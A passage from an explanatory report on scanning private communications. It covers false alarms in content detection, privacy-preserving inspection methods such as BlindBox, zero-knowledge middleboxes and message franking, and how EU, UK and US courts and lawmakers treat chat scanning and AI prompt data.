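Two detectors rarely make unrelated mistakes, which limits how much combining them reduces false alarms. A bath-time photo that confuses one classifier will probably confuse another. If two detectors each had a false positive rate of 0.1% and their mistakes were unrelated, they would jointly flag one harmless image in a million, and the image service would have about 980 true and 1,000 false alarms a day. If the second detector instead wrongly confirmed one in ten of the first one's false alarms, 100,000 would remain and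 precision would be about 1%. An independent signal, such as the age of a sender's domain or a burst of messages to strangers, is much better, and neither example requires reading content. If the extra signal is the rest of the conversation or last month's prompts, the defender has to read more to get fewer false alarms.

Human reviewers can keep false alarms from reaching the police. The Commission found that reviewers confirmed the overwhelming majority of flagged material. But they have to look at the content, and the less precise the software is, the more innocent content they see. If each picture took ten seconds, checking the image service's million daily alarms would take nearly 350 people working eight-hour shifts. They would look at about 1,000 lawful private pictures for every unlawful one.

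Some companies avoid this by reporting hash matches automatically, without anyone opening the file. That protects the sender's privacy from the company's staff, but it leaves the police to review the file. A US appeals court held in 2021 that the authorities need a warrant to open a reported file that the company has not viewed, and the Stanford researchers found that this slows investigations. A correct match with a carefully checked list may justify skipping the company's review, but a classifier's guess about a new picture doesn't.

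Forrester reports that Anthropic gave reducing false positives as one reason for storing prompts for 30 days. A company that immediately deletes every flagged request has trouble finding out which ones were harmless. But it could learn much of this from users who choose to send in wrongly blocked requests, or from a small random sample, without keeping everyone's prompts for a month.

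## Defences that do not expose content

Reducing false alarms often means reading more, which makes the argument's fifth premise, that nothing less intrusive does nearly as well, more important. Several defences challenge this premise. Some examine encrypted traffic without decrypting it. Others use cryptography or sealed hardware to check content without letting any person read it. The rest make the attack fail or help its target report it, so no intermediary has to read the content.

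### Recognising malware by its traffic

An encrypted connection still shows most of the greeting that opens it, along with the sizes and timing of its packets, the small units in which data travels. In *Deciphering Malware's use of TLS (without Decryption)*, Cisco researchers Anderson, Paul and McGrew (2016) tested whether this is enough to detect malware. They studied millions of encrypted connections, including tens of thousands made by malware from 18 families. Malware used TLS differently from ordinary software on company networks, and a single connection was often enough to identify the malware family.

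Malware families that kept changing their use of cryptography were harder to classify. An attacker who knows about the method can build malware on the same TLS software as a popular browser, and AI coding tools make this easier. The researchers collected the malware's traffic in a sandbox, an isolated test machine, and had to correct for the traces it left in the connections. Many later datasets contain similar traces that nobody corrected for.

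### Test scores that are too high

Papers on recent traffic classifiers report excellent results on public datasets. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut in Generalization*, tested three of these classifiers. They first divided connections at random between training and testing, so the same computer could appear in both. They then kept all connections started by the same computer together, in either training or testing. With this change, the F1 score of YaTC, a leading model, fell from 99.1 to 75.2 out of 100 on a dataset that includes malware, and from 78.3 to 23.2 on a dataset of ordinary and VPN traffic.

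The model had partly learned to recognise individual computers. If one infected laptop supplies many of the malware examples, its internet address identifies them perfectly in the test but is useless on any other network. In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues varied the share of source addresses that appeared in both the training and test data. Raising that share from none to all increased accuracy by about 32 points, but by only about 8 when they hid addresses and other identifiers. *FlowCLIP* (2026) points out that some earlier studies split the data by packet, so pieces of the same connection ended up in both training and testing.

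The labels can be wrong too. Huang and Yang (2026), in *SoK: How Are Flows Labeled?*, audited 13 public datasets. In one, the label "Skype" covered everything a computer sent during a Skype session, including background traffic from Windows. Other datasets keep only connections whose site name matches the website visited, although a single page may load material from many servers. In Huang and Yang's own recordings of website visits, that rule kept 13.6% of the relevant connections. Classifiers trained on only those connections lost 13 to 43 points of balanced accuracy (the average share of each category they get right) when tested on all of the connections.

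Outdated datasets are a further problem. Wickramasinghe and colleagues (2025) found in *SoK: Decoding the Enigma of Encrypted Network Traffic Classifiers* that older datasets contain unencrypted traffic and obsolete ciphers, so classifiers do well in tests but fail on modern networks.

Most of this work concerns recognising apps and websites, so it doesn't prove that malware detection fails. A score of 75 on computers the model has never seen is still useful. But suppose a classifier catches 75% of malicious connections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. At the company gateway in the earlier example, where 100 in a million connections are malicious, it would raise 75 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. These alarms could help a security team decide which laptops to examine first, but they would be a poor reason to block anything. The classifier also can't recognise a customer list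 in an upload.

The method can also harm privacy. *Limitless HTTP in an HTTPS World* (2018) describes ways to infer what happens inside an encrypted web connection without decrypting it. A review by the EU's cybersecurity agency, summarised in *A Survey of Privacy-Preserving Techniques for Encrypted Traffic Inspection over Network Middleboxes* (Poh, Divakaran and colleagues, 2021), judged machine learning largely effective at detecting encrypted malware and at identifying websites, locations and information about users. A bank could use the same equipment to look for infected laptops or to work out that Ben visits a clinic's website.

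### Searching encrypted text for keywords

A middlebox is a device on the network that inspects or changes passing traffic, such as the bank's proxy. *BlindBox* (Sherry, Lan and colleagues, 2015) describes one that can search for keywords without decrypting the text. The sender encrypts the traffic normally and also sends a second copy, cut into short fragments and encrypted under a separate key. The middlebox holds the suspicious keywords encrypted under the same key but does not have the key itself. A match between an encrypted fragment and an encrypted keyword reveals that the word occurs and where, but virtually nothing about the rest of the text.

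Detecting some attacks takes more than a keyword search, so BlindBox has a second mode in which a match lets the middlebox decrypt the whole connection. Sherry and colleagues call this "probable cause privacy", after the suspicion that US police need for a search.

BlindBox could search 186 megabits per second on one processor core, faster than a common unencrypted inspection tool of the time. Starting a connection took under a second with tens of keywords, but up to a minute and a half with thousands. *PrivBox* (Wu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reduced the set-up time to about 46 milliseconds in a test of ten consecutive sessions by reusing earlier computation. PrivBox encrypts around 4,700 fragments a second, which suits short messages better than large files.

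The main obstacle to adopting BlindBox, more than speed, is that both the browser and the website have to support it. Poh and colleagues, drawing on conversations with industry, see no reason why large websites would make costly changes so that other companies could inspect their own staff's traffic. BlindBox also needs at least one honest endpoint. If malware on Ben's laptop encrypts stolen files before sending them to the attacker's server, the fragments won't match any detection rule.

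### Proving that a request follows the rules

Zero-knowledge proofs do not require websites to change. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. *Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes* (Grubbs, Arun and colleagues, 2022) uses them to let a user's device show that an encrypted message complies with a network's rules.

Suppose a school must block adult websites and a pupil brings her own laptop. The school can't install a root certificate on it, and the laptop encrypts its address lookups, so the school can't see which sites she wants to visit. The protocol then has four steps:

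1. The laptop joins the network, and the school's middlebox sends it the list of blocked sites.
2. The laptop opens a TLS connection to an outside lookup service, which gives the two of them a session key K. It sends the middlebox a hash of K, which is a fingerprint that doesn't reveal the key, and a proof that K really came from this handshake.
3. The pupil enters a web address. The laptop encrypts the lookup into a ciphertext C and proves this statement: "I know a key with that hash, it decrypts C into a lookup, and the site in the lookup is not on the list."
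4. The middlebox checks the proof and forwards C. It learns only that the lookup is allowed. For a blocked site no valid proof exists, so the laptop shows an error.

With the ciphers in TLS 1.3, a cheat can construct a ciphertext that decrypts into different messages under different keys. Without the hash in step 2, she could send a forbidden lookup and give a valid proof about a harmless one.

The first prototype took about 14 seconds to produce the opening proof and 3 to 8 seconds for each later one. Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues, in *Zombie* (2024), cut this sharply, partly by doing work in advance. TLS 1.3 encrypts a message M by combining it with a pad, a random-looking string of bits derived from K and the packet's number:

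C = pad ⊕ M

The symbol ⊕ flips each bit of M wherever the pad has a 1. Since the pad doesn't depend on M, the laptop can compute it and prove that it did so correctly while the pupil is still reading the last page. Generating the pad accounts for nearly two-thirds of what the laptop has to prove.

An ordinary lookup takes about 20 milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues measured an extra 406 milliseconds with their basic version, using a list of two million domains, and an extra 256 milliseconds when work was done in advance. The added delay falls to zero if the middlebox forwards the lookup at once and checks the proof afterwards, but then a forbidden lookup can get out before the middlebox detects it. Each proof is 30 kilobytes, compared with 255 bytes for the lookup itself. Their 16-core middlebox handled only 380 lookups a second, even when it checked proofs in batches. A school with 1,000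 pupils would exceed that if each pupil's device made one lookup every two seconds.

These results are strong evidence against the fifth premise for blocklists. Grubbs and colleagues hope their work will stop people from justifying surveillance with the claim that enforcing a policy requires plaintext. For searching whole documents, however, the evidence supports the premise. Zhang and colleagues also tested rules that look for US bank account, passport and social security numbers. Proving that a 2,000-byte message contained none took 6.4 seconds and about 10 gigabytes of memory. At that rate, a one-megabyte file would take nearly an hour. Running a language model inside such a proof would take vastly more computation.

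The middlebox in Zombie can enforce only rules that the laptop also has, which is a drawback for a security company that wants to hide its rules from attackers. The network blocks encrypted lookups from devices without the software until they fall back to unencrypted ones. A determined pupil can still use a VPN. Grubbs and colleagues deliberately leave this possible because they think that trying to stop all circumvention would turn filtering into censorship.

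### Handing over only some of the keys

A company that needs to read some traffic can leave the rest encrypted. *Passive, Transparent, and Selective TLS Decryption for Network Security Monitoring* (Wilkens, Haas and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to inspect TLS traffic without a forged certificate. Ben's browser connects directly to the website and checks its real certificate. His laptop then sends the session keys for selected connections to the bank's monitoring system, which decrypts only those. If the laptop keeps the keys for his webmail, the bank's network can't read his mail, even if someone changes the monitor's settings.

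In tests, analysing the encrypted traffic took about 2.5 times as much processing as analysing the same traffic in plaintext. Holding traffic for 40 milliseconds allowed the keys to arrive in time for 99.99% of connections. The method avoids the weak outside connections that Durumeric and colleagues found behind company proxies.

Selective decryption works only if the software on the laptop provides its encryption keys. Malware with its own encryption code won't, although a connection without keys might deserve attention. The bank also still decides what to decrypt on a laptop it manages. Selective decryption therefore reduces the intrusion but doesn't end it. It shows that a company can have a good reason to decrypt some traffic without having one to decrypt Ben's mailbox.

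### Checking a secret list in public

Private hash matching, the technique behind Apple's abandoned photo scanner, requires users to trust whoever compiled the secret list of images it searches for. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) adds three cryptographic checks. Outside groups can certify that they approved the list, in a way anyone can verify. The service can prove that a particular lawful picture isn't on the list without revealing what is. Users also eventually find out if the system wrongly flagged one of their photos.

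The second check would help a political group that feared a government had added the group's poster. But it works only for pictures someone thinks to ask about, and the certificate is only as trustworthy as the groups that sign it. None of the checks would expose the hidden face recognition that Jain and colleagues built into a hashing network. Scheffler and colleagues accept that technology alone can't fully resolve these problems of trust.

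### Inspection inside sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment lets ordinary software read the content while hiding it from the machine's operator. Researchers have put inspection software in such environments on users' own computers (a system called EndBox), on middleboxes and on rented cloud servers.

Remote attestation gives a user evidence that a distant computer is running the right software. When the program starts, the computer's chip computes a hash of the program's code and signs the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. The user's laptop checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it expects. It sends the key that decrypts the user's data only if both checks pass.

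Attestation shows that an exact program is running on a genuine chip, isolated from the operator. It doesn't show that the program is free of mistakes or does what its supplier promised. If the supplier keeps the code secret, the hash identifies a program that nobody outside the supplier has examined. Attestation also doesn't limit what the program sends out, so an approved program could forward every message.

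Users have to trust the chip as well. Zhang and colleagues avoid this hardware because researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from it, for example by measuring power use or electromagnetic emissions. These attacks are easier for someone with physical access to the machine, and in a data centre that is the operator, whom the hardware is supposed to keep out. A zero-knowledge proof has the advantage that the pupil's secrets never leave her laptop.

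Older versions also had practical limits. Wilkens and colleagues noted in 2021 that EndBox required changes to every program that needed the plaintext, and that ShieldBox, a cloud system, had little memory and ran many operations slowly.

Still, of the techniques that hide content from the operator, this is probably the only one that could run a large classifier on a month of prompts at a reasonable cost. Tetali argues that an AI company does not need broad access to users' data to keep its service safe, and wants to combine such hardware with encryption so that people no longer have routine access to the data.

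### Who chooses what the system looks for

These techniques can hide a message's content but still reveal the result of a check. If a middlebox searches for a clinic's name and reports a match, the operator has learned the fact that mattered most to the patient, even though the rest of her message stayed secret. The cryptography prevents the operator from learning anything beyond the result, but someone still has to decide what to check for.

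| Design | What the operator learns | Who chooses the target | Can users see the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic classifier | An estimate for each connection | Whoever trains it | Usually not |
| BlindBox, keyword mode | Which keywords occur, and where | The company that writes the rules | No |
| BlindBox, probable cause mode | The whole connection after a match | The company that writes the rules | No |
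| Zombie | That a message complies | The network's administrator | Yes |
| Hash matching with public checks | Which photos match | The organisations behind the list | No, but they can verify some facts |
| Trusted execution environment | Whatever the program sends out | Whoever writes and updates the program | Only if the supplier publishes it |

Sherry and colleagues, using the example of a political dissident, advise against using BlindBox where a government can control both the middlebox and the company that writes the rules, because the two together could search for any sensitive term. Wu and colleagues found that P2DPI, a faster successor, was weaker still, because a government that coerced only the rule writer could turn an approved encrypted rule into a valid rule for a different word, and repeat this until it had reconstructed what people were sending. An earlier successor, PrivDPI,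 had already proved vulnerable to its rule writer. PrivBox prevents such forgery by splitting the secrets so that neither party can create a rule alone, but a trusted rule writer could still propose a bad rule in the normal way.

Publishing a filter's rules, as in Zombie, gives users the best protection against an unannounced change in the filter's purpose, but it also lets attackers see what to avoid. This matters little for a list of adult sites, since a pupil who knows a site is listed still can't reach it without circumventing the filter. It matters more for malware, because an attacker can test new code against the rules before using it.

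### Logins that a fake site cannot use

Some defences work without judging whether a message is malicious. Phishing-resistant login, mostly known as passkeys or security keys, leaves no password to steal. When Ben registers with his employer's site, his device creates a pair of keys and gives the site the public one. To log him in, the site sends a random number. His browser adds the address of the page he is really on, and the device signs both with the private key for that address.

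The copied login page has a different address, so the device has no matching key and signs nothing. Even if it did sign, the signature would contain the fake page's address, so the real site would reject it. A six-digit code from a phone offers no such protection, because Ben can type it into the fake page and the thief can use it on the real one within seconds.

An attacker would therefore gain far less from a phishing email that asks Ben to sign in, even a well-tailored one. The login method does not protect him if an email persuades him to open malware or pay a false invoice. It also helps little if the site lets anyone who claims to have lost a device use a password instead.

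Patching has the same advantage against automated break-ins. Attackers can't use a flaw that the organisation has repaired, however quickly their software finds it. The NCSC thought good security practice could have prevented nearly all the recent attacks it had seen. The fifth premise looks false for these two threats, which make up much of the AI-enabled attack traffic described earlier.

### Reports that the platform can check

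If Ben receives the phishing note through an end-to-end encrypted app and reports it, the service can't tell whether he made it up, because it never saw the text. Message franking solves this. The sender's phone attaches a commitment to each message, which is a code computed from the text and a key that travels inside the encrypted message. Nobody without the key can learn the text from the commitment. When the service delivers the message, it uses its own secret key to add a stamp to the commitment. To report the note, Ben sends the text, the key from the message and the stamp, and the service checks that they match. The service still can't read messages he doesn't report.

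A good scheme must prevent Ben from reporting a message that the sender never sent, and prevent the sender from sending a message that Ben can't report. Facebook was the first to use message franking, but its original design let senders send messages that couldn't be reported.

Moderators usually need several messages to judge a conversation, and a reporter can mislead them by leaving some out. Suppose Ben writes that he got a new job and then that his car has been stolen, and a friend replies "Congratulations!" If Ben reports only the last two messages, the friend seems cruel. *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari and Ristenpart, 2025) describes a scheme in which the service counts the messages each person has sent and received (four counts for two people) and stamps the current counts on every message. Moderators can then tell from a report how many messages are missing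 and which ones each person had received before replying.

Franking makes reports reliable, but it only helps when someone reports a message. Francia and colleagues' survey showed that many people who spot a suspicious message don't plan to report it, and two people who willingly exchange abuse images will report nothing. None of the other measures described here can find those images in an encrypted chat without some form of scanning, so the fifth premise is hardest to refute in this case.

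### Finding AI agents without reading their prompts

Employers also worry about shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use without approval. Agents are a particular concern because they can run commands on a laptop with the user's permissions. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) presents an open-source Windows program that looks for such agents without reading prompts, conversations or file contents.

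Every hour, the program lists the running processes and the outside services each has contacted. It compares these with a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 addresses of AI services, and also checks settings, installed software and traces of past use. If it finds an unapproved agent, it asks the user to acknowledge a notice and records the finding for the employer, but it blocks nothing. The notice matters because people dislike secret inspection. In a survey of 1,976 people cited by Poh and colleagues, 83% said that anyone inspecting encrypted traffic should first notify them or get their consent.

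Behaviour alone did not reliably distinguish AI agents from ordinary developer tools, many of which also keep a connection open and run commands. Canale and Soulis tested this with "twins", copies of their test agents that contacted a service unrelated to AI. Two simple behavioural rules flagged every twin, while the researchers' program flagged none and found all 12 test agents in most runs.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The agents were artificial, all the tests ran on one laptop, and the researchers had corrected the program after seeing earlier results from the same tests. The program missed agents that ran only briefly and those that reached a model through an unlisted relay. An agent that connected intermittently appeared in about one scan in three. If that rate held and the scans were independent, eight hourly scans in a working day would catch it 96% of the time.

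The program reduces privacy by showing the employer which AI tools each person uses, but it reveals far less than a proxy that reads the prompts. It also detects less than a proxy can. The bank can use it to find an unapproved agent running on Ben's laptop, but not to learn whether Ben gave the agent a list of customers with overdue loans.

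## What courts have required and legislatures have decided

A bank concerned about unapproved AI tools can run a program that only lists the tools in use, or a proxy that reads what employees type into them. In much of Europe, judges and regulators limit this choice by asking whether a less intrusive measure would have been enough. They ask the same about messaging apps. American courts start by asking whether the government or a private company did the reading.

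### The European proportionality test

Two European courts matter here. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence in 46 countries. The Court of Justice of the EU in Luxembourg applies the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Under Article 52(1) of the Charter, a measure that limits a right has to pass five tests:

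1. A law provides for it, clearly enough that people can foresee its effects.
2. It leaves the essence of the right intact.
3. It is suitable, meaning that it can help achieve a legitimate aim.
4. It is necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would do about as well.
5. Its benefits are not out of proportion to the intrusion.

The last three tests resemble the premises about detection, alternatives and harm in the argument for reading private content. The second test, that a measure must not destroy the essence of a right, has no counterpart in that argument, and no benefit can justify a measure that fails it. In the first *Schrems* case (2015), the Luxembourg court held that a law giving public authorities general access to the content of communications fails this test.

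Suppose a law ordered Ana's messaging app to compare her photos with a list of known abuse images. The order would be suitable, since matching finds these images. It might be necessary in an end-to-end encrypted chat between two willing offenders, where little else works, but that would be hard to argue for a service where users or account data reveal most offenders. The last test would weigh the images found against the number of innocent people checked, and LinkedIn's results show that a scan of millions of items can find few images. It is less clear whether the order would touch the essence of the right, because software that reveals nothing about photos that don't match may not count as accessing their content. A classifier that assesses every picture would do worse on the last two tests.

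### Why sifting by software counts as an intrusion

French law let the authorities require telecoms companies to run software over their customers' traffic and location data to look for connections that might reveal a terrorist threat. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU Court of Justice held that this analysis interferes with the rights of everyone whose data the software processes, even if nobody later looks at the results. The ruling contradicts Posner's view that sifting by machine invades nobody's privacy.

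The court allowed the practice only while a state faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable, only for a limited time, and only if a court or an independent body can review the decision and issue a binding ruling. Since software makes mistakes, a person must also re-examine each positive result before the authorities act against anyone.

That case was about metadata. If analysing everyone's metadata requires a national emergency, a law ordering companies to scan everyone's messages for ordinary crime ought to face at least as strict a test. Defenders of scanning can reply that the French software looked for vague patterns, whereas a hash match looks for particular illegal files and is rarely wrong. They can also reply that the French state ordered the analysis, whereas some companies scan voluntarily. The first reply is strong for known images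 but doesn't help defend classifiers. The second is weaker, because Article 52(1) also applies when a law permits companies to intrude.

### Podchasov v. Russia

In July 2017 Russia's security service, the FSB, ordered the messaging company Telegram to hand over the information needed to decrypt the messages of six people suspected of terrorism-related activity. Telegram refused, saying it could not do this without weakening the encryption for everyone who used its end-to-end encrypted chats. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in his favour in February 2024.

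The judges accepted that criminals use encryption and that investigating terrorism is a legitimate aim. But they found that the measure could not be limited to suspects and would affect everyone, including people who posed no threat. They also noted calls for ways of investigating that leave encryption intact. They concluded that a legal duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate because it risked forcing providers to weaken encryption for all users.

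Russia had left the Council of Europe in 2022, so the judgment matters mainly as a precedent for the remaining members. Whether it covers client-side scanning is debatable. Scanning leaves the cipher intact, so a government could argue that a scanning law is not a duty to decrypt. The court's reasoning about suspects and everyone else fits scanning better than its conclusion does, because a scanner in an app also checks people nobody suspects. A court that followed this reasoning would probably reject a general scanning order, but a court could also limit the judgment to the facts of the Telegram case and find that it doesn't apply to scanning.

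### What the data protection authorities advised

On 11 May 2022, the European Commission proposed a permanent law against online child abuse. That July, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, assessed the proposal in their *Joint Opinion 4/2022*.

The two bodies mainly criticized the detection orders. The proposal allowed an order when there was a significant risk that people were using a service for abuse, but it defined that risk so loosely that authorities in different countries could reach very different results. The two bodies warned that, in practice, the orders could become a basis for scanning almost everyone's communications. They had the fewest objections to scanning for known images. They considered scanning for new images and grooming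 too intrusive and the software too error-prone, and recommended removing both kinds of scanning from the proposal. They also wanted the proposal to exclude audio messages and state clearly that it would not weaken encryption.

The opinion is not binding, and it predates much of the recent improvement in classifiers. Better software would address the point about errors, but the search would be just as general.

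### Four years of negotiation over one EU law

The EU's Parliament and its Council, which represents the national governments, must agree on a law before it can take effect. They negotiate in trilogues, meetings that the Commission also attends. The Parliament and Council disagree about who may be scanned under the child abuse law and who decides.

| | Mandatory scanning | Voluntary scanning of everyone | End-to-end encrypted messages |
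|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2022 | Yes, on the order of a court or an independent administrative authority | Replaced by orders | Included |
| Parliament, 2023 | Yes, but only of suspects and on a court's order | No permanent permission | Excluded |
| Council, November 2025 | No | Permanent permission | Protected by a general clause on encryption |
| Leaked draft, late 2026 | Yes, on the order of an independent administrative authority | Permanent permission | Disputed |

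The governments took three and a half years to agree on the third row. Denmark, which then chaired the Council, dropped mandatory scanning in November 2025, and the governments' ambassadors approved the revised text on 26 November. Paulic reports in *Political negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament* that Magnus Brunner, the EU's home affairs commissioner, was disappointed by the weakened text and preferred the Parliament's version.

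Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, summarizes the dispute between the Council and the Parliament as whether services may voluntarily scan all users or must scan suspected users. The Council's text would not force any service to scan, but it would expose far more people to scanning than the Parliament's. Under the reasoning in *La Quadrature du Net*, the Parliament's text is probably easier to defend in court.

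### How the old permission lapsed

While these talks went on, companies that scanned voluntarily relied on a temporary law from 2021 that was due to expire on 3 April 2026. It suspended part of the ePrivacy Directive, the EU law that protects the confidentiality of electronic communications.

On 11 March the Parliament voted 458 to 103 for an extension with conditions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament approves Commission's proposal to extend ePrivacy Directive derogation*). The Council supported the Commission's original proposal, a two-year extension to April 2028, without amendment. Talks reached an impasse on 16 March (Agence Europe, *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail*, 2026), and a final vote in the Parliament on 26 March confirmed that the permission would end.

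The gap lasted almost four months but had less effect than either side might have expected, because several large companies kept scanning anyway.

### Regulation (EU) 2026/1881

The Council adopted a new temporary law on 24 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council adopted Regulation extending the ePrivacy derogation for child sexual abuse detection* (2026). It applies until 3 April 2028. It allows companies to search their services for child sexual abuse material, such as Microsoft searching Outlook, Google searching Gmail and Meta searching Instagram (Kurier, *EU einig bei „Chatkontrolle*, 2026).

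The text, the European Parliament and Council's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), concedes that voluntary scanning interferes with the rights of all users and then sets conditions meant to make it proportionate:

- Companies may look only for child sexual abuse material and for grooming, and may not scan audio.
- They must use the least intrusive technology available and keep errors as low as possible.
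- A person must confirm any new image or suspected grooming before the company reports it. Known images don't need this step.
- Companies must tell users about the scanning and give them a way to complain.
- They must delete the data within 12 months of detecting suspected abuse, or sooner if they no longer need it.

The law does not apply to messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be applied" cover a photo that the phone is about to encrypt, so a service can't use this law to justify client-side scanning.

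The other condition is that software that scans text must be unable to work out the substance of a message and able only to detect patterns that point to possible abuse. A program that looks for key phrases and a large age difference fits this wording, but a language model is hard to reconcile with it, because the model detects grooming by interpreting the conversation and could summarise it on request. A company might argue that a model restricted to answering yes or no meets the condition, and regulators will have to decide whether the limit applies to what the software can do or to what it reports.

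The law also requires better statistics, because poor ones have made earlier scanning hard to judge. The Commission has to design a standard form for companies' reports, which must list each technology's errors separately. Governments have to publish how many children the reports helped to identify and how many offenders were convicted. The Commission must then assess whether the permission is proportionate, but not until 18 months after the law took effect, in early 2028. The permission expires around two months later, so lawmakers will probably negotiate its replacement without the evaluation.

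The law lifts the confidentiality rule, but each company still needs a legal basis for processing the data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

### The state of the talks in December 2026

The sixth trilogue, on 29 September, ended without agreement on scanning private chats (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), a Swedish campaigner's summary of the Council's note on the meeting, explains why. Ireland, which chairs the Council until the end of the year, had no mandate to accept the Parliament's targeted orders for private messages. Some governments opposed orders against specific users, and others opposed orders that would lead to indiscriminate scanning. Some governments might accept certain safeguards for voluntary scanning, such as written search plans and later review, if these did not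 hinder or delay the scanning.

By late November the Council was apparently considering how to bypass the Parliament's negotiating team, as Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*. On 1 December the French outlet Contexte published a leaked text, which Reuter (2026) describes in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. Ireland proposed to make voluntary scanning permanent and to drop the explicit protection of end-to-end encrypted messages from that part of the law. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning.

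Reports differ on what the draft does to encrypted chats. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), written just before the leak, describes them as provisionally out of scope. Fazi's opinion column *The EU is sneaking mass surveillance through the backdoor* (2026) accepts that they would stay excluded but objects that the draft doesn't rule out scanning on the device. Both accounts can be right, because a law that excludes encrypted messages can still leave room for a scanner that reads them before encryption, unless it also excludes messages to which encryption "will be applied".

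According to Fazi, the draft would also let an independent administrative authority order a provider to scan all its users' messages without going to court. The Commission's 2022 proposal had included such authorities, so this would partly restore what the governments removed in 2025. Konstantin Macher of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German digital rights group, told Reuter's outlet that adding measures to mass surveillance was not a compromise between mass surveillance and targeted measures.

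The ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss a new negotiating mandate. Breyer (2026) notes in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists had urged them to abandon indiscriminate scanning. Writing that afternoon, Reuter reported no result and thought it far from certain that negotiators would finish at the trilogue planned for 8 December. Three days later, Fazi was still relying on the leaked draft to describe the plan. If the talks fail, companies can keep scanning unencrypted messages until April 2028.

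### Section 121 of the UK's Online Safety Act

The UK has passed the kind of power that EU governments are still debating. Section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, require a service to use accredited technology to find child sexual abuse material in both private messages and public posts. For terrorist content, the power covers only public posts. Ofcom can also require a company to make its best efforts to develop a suitable technology.

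Before issuing such a notice, which can last up to 36 months, Ofcom must obtain a report from a skilled person, warn the company, and consider whether less intrusive measures would work and how the notice would affect privacy and free expression. Most importantly, the technology must meet government-approved minimum standards of accuracy. Ofcom consulted on these standards from December 2024 to March 2025, and by the end of 2025 it had not issued a notice.

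The section doesn't mention encryption, so nothing in its wording exempts end-to-end encrypted apps. In September 2023 a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom could require scanning only where it was technically feasible and the technology met the accuracy standards. The statement may guide Ofcom, but it is not part of the Act, and a later government could take a different view of what is feasible.

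An accuracy test can't settle whether a notice is proportionate, because the share of flags that are correct also depends on how rare abuse is on the service. UK courts would have to apply Article 8 and take *Podchasov* into account, so a company given a notice for an encrypted app would have a reasonable case against it.

### Private searches in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. It does not restrict a company that searches its own service, so an AI company can scan prompts and a mail provider can scan photos without a warrant.

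Once a company reports what it found, the private search doctrine determines how much the police may look at without a warrant. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents needed no warrant to look again at what the employees had already seen. They could also test the powder without one, because the test could show only whether it was cocaine and so compromised no legitimate privacy interest.

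A hash match resembles the powder test because it reveals only whether a file is a known illegal image. Two federal appeals courts, in 2018 and 2020, therefore let police open files that a company had matched but not viewed. The 2021 decision required a warrant for such files, and another appeals court agreed with it in 2024. The case for a warrant is stronger when a classifier flags the content, because an officer who opens a chat labelled "possible threat" learns more than the label showed and may find that the chat was harmless. In the Florida case, Anthropic's staff had read the woman's messages before they contacted the authorities, so officers probably would not have needed a warrant to read the same messages.

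### A duty to report and a duty to search

US law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material to NCMEC when they know about it. The same statute states that it does not require them to monitor users or look for such material.

Carsten Rosenow was convicted of child sexual exploitation offences after Yahoo and Facebook reported him. He argued that the companies' legal duty to report child sexual abuse material made them agents of the government and their searches unconstitutional. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), a federal appeals court rejected this argument, holding that a duty to report is different from a duty to search and that the companies had their own reasons for keeping the material off their services.

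If Congress ordered companies to scan private content, courts would probably treat the scans as government searches. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court held that drug tests by private railways counted as government searches because federal rules encouraged them and gave the government access to the results. Mandated scans would then need a warrant or a recognised exception, and defendants could ask courts to exclude the evidence. This makes a scanning mandate riskier for American prosecutors than for European ones, and helps explain why US law relies on voluntary scanning.

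### How older cases apply to AI prompts

The police may also seek a customer's prompts from an AI company on their own initiative. Whether they need a warrant depends on how courts extend three older decisions.

In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), investigators had obtained about 27,000 of a businessman's emails from his internet provider without a warrant. A federal appeals court held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in the contents of their email even though the provider can read them. Prompts are also text that a customer entrusts to a company, so the same reasoning supports protecting them. But the court added that a provider might defeat that expectation by announcing that it intends to "audit, inspect, and monitor" emails, and AI companies now announce something very similar. If a court took that remark literally, customers of a company that is open about its monitoring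 could get less protection, which would perversely reward secrecy.

Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to a business. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply this doctrine to phone location records covering 127 days of one man's movements, because the records revealed so much and phones create them automatically. Months of chatbot conversations can reveal at least as much about a person's health, beliefs and debts. But users type their prompts deliberately, so the Court's point about automatic collection is weaker for chatbots.

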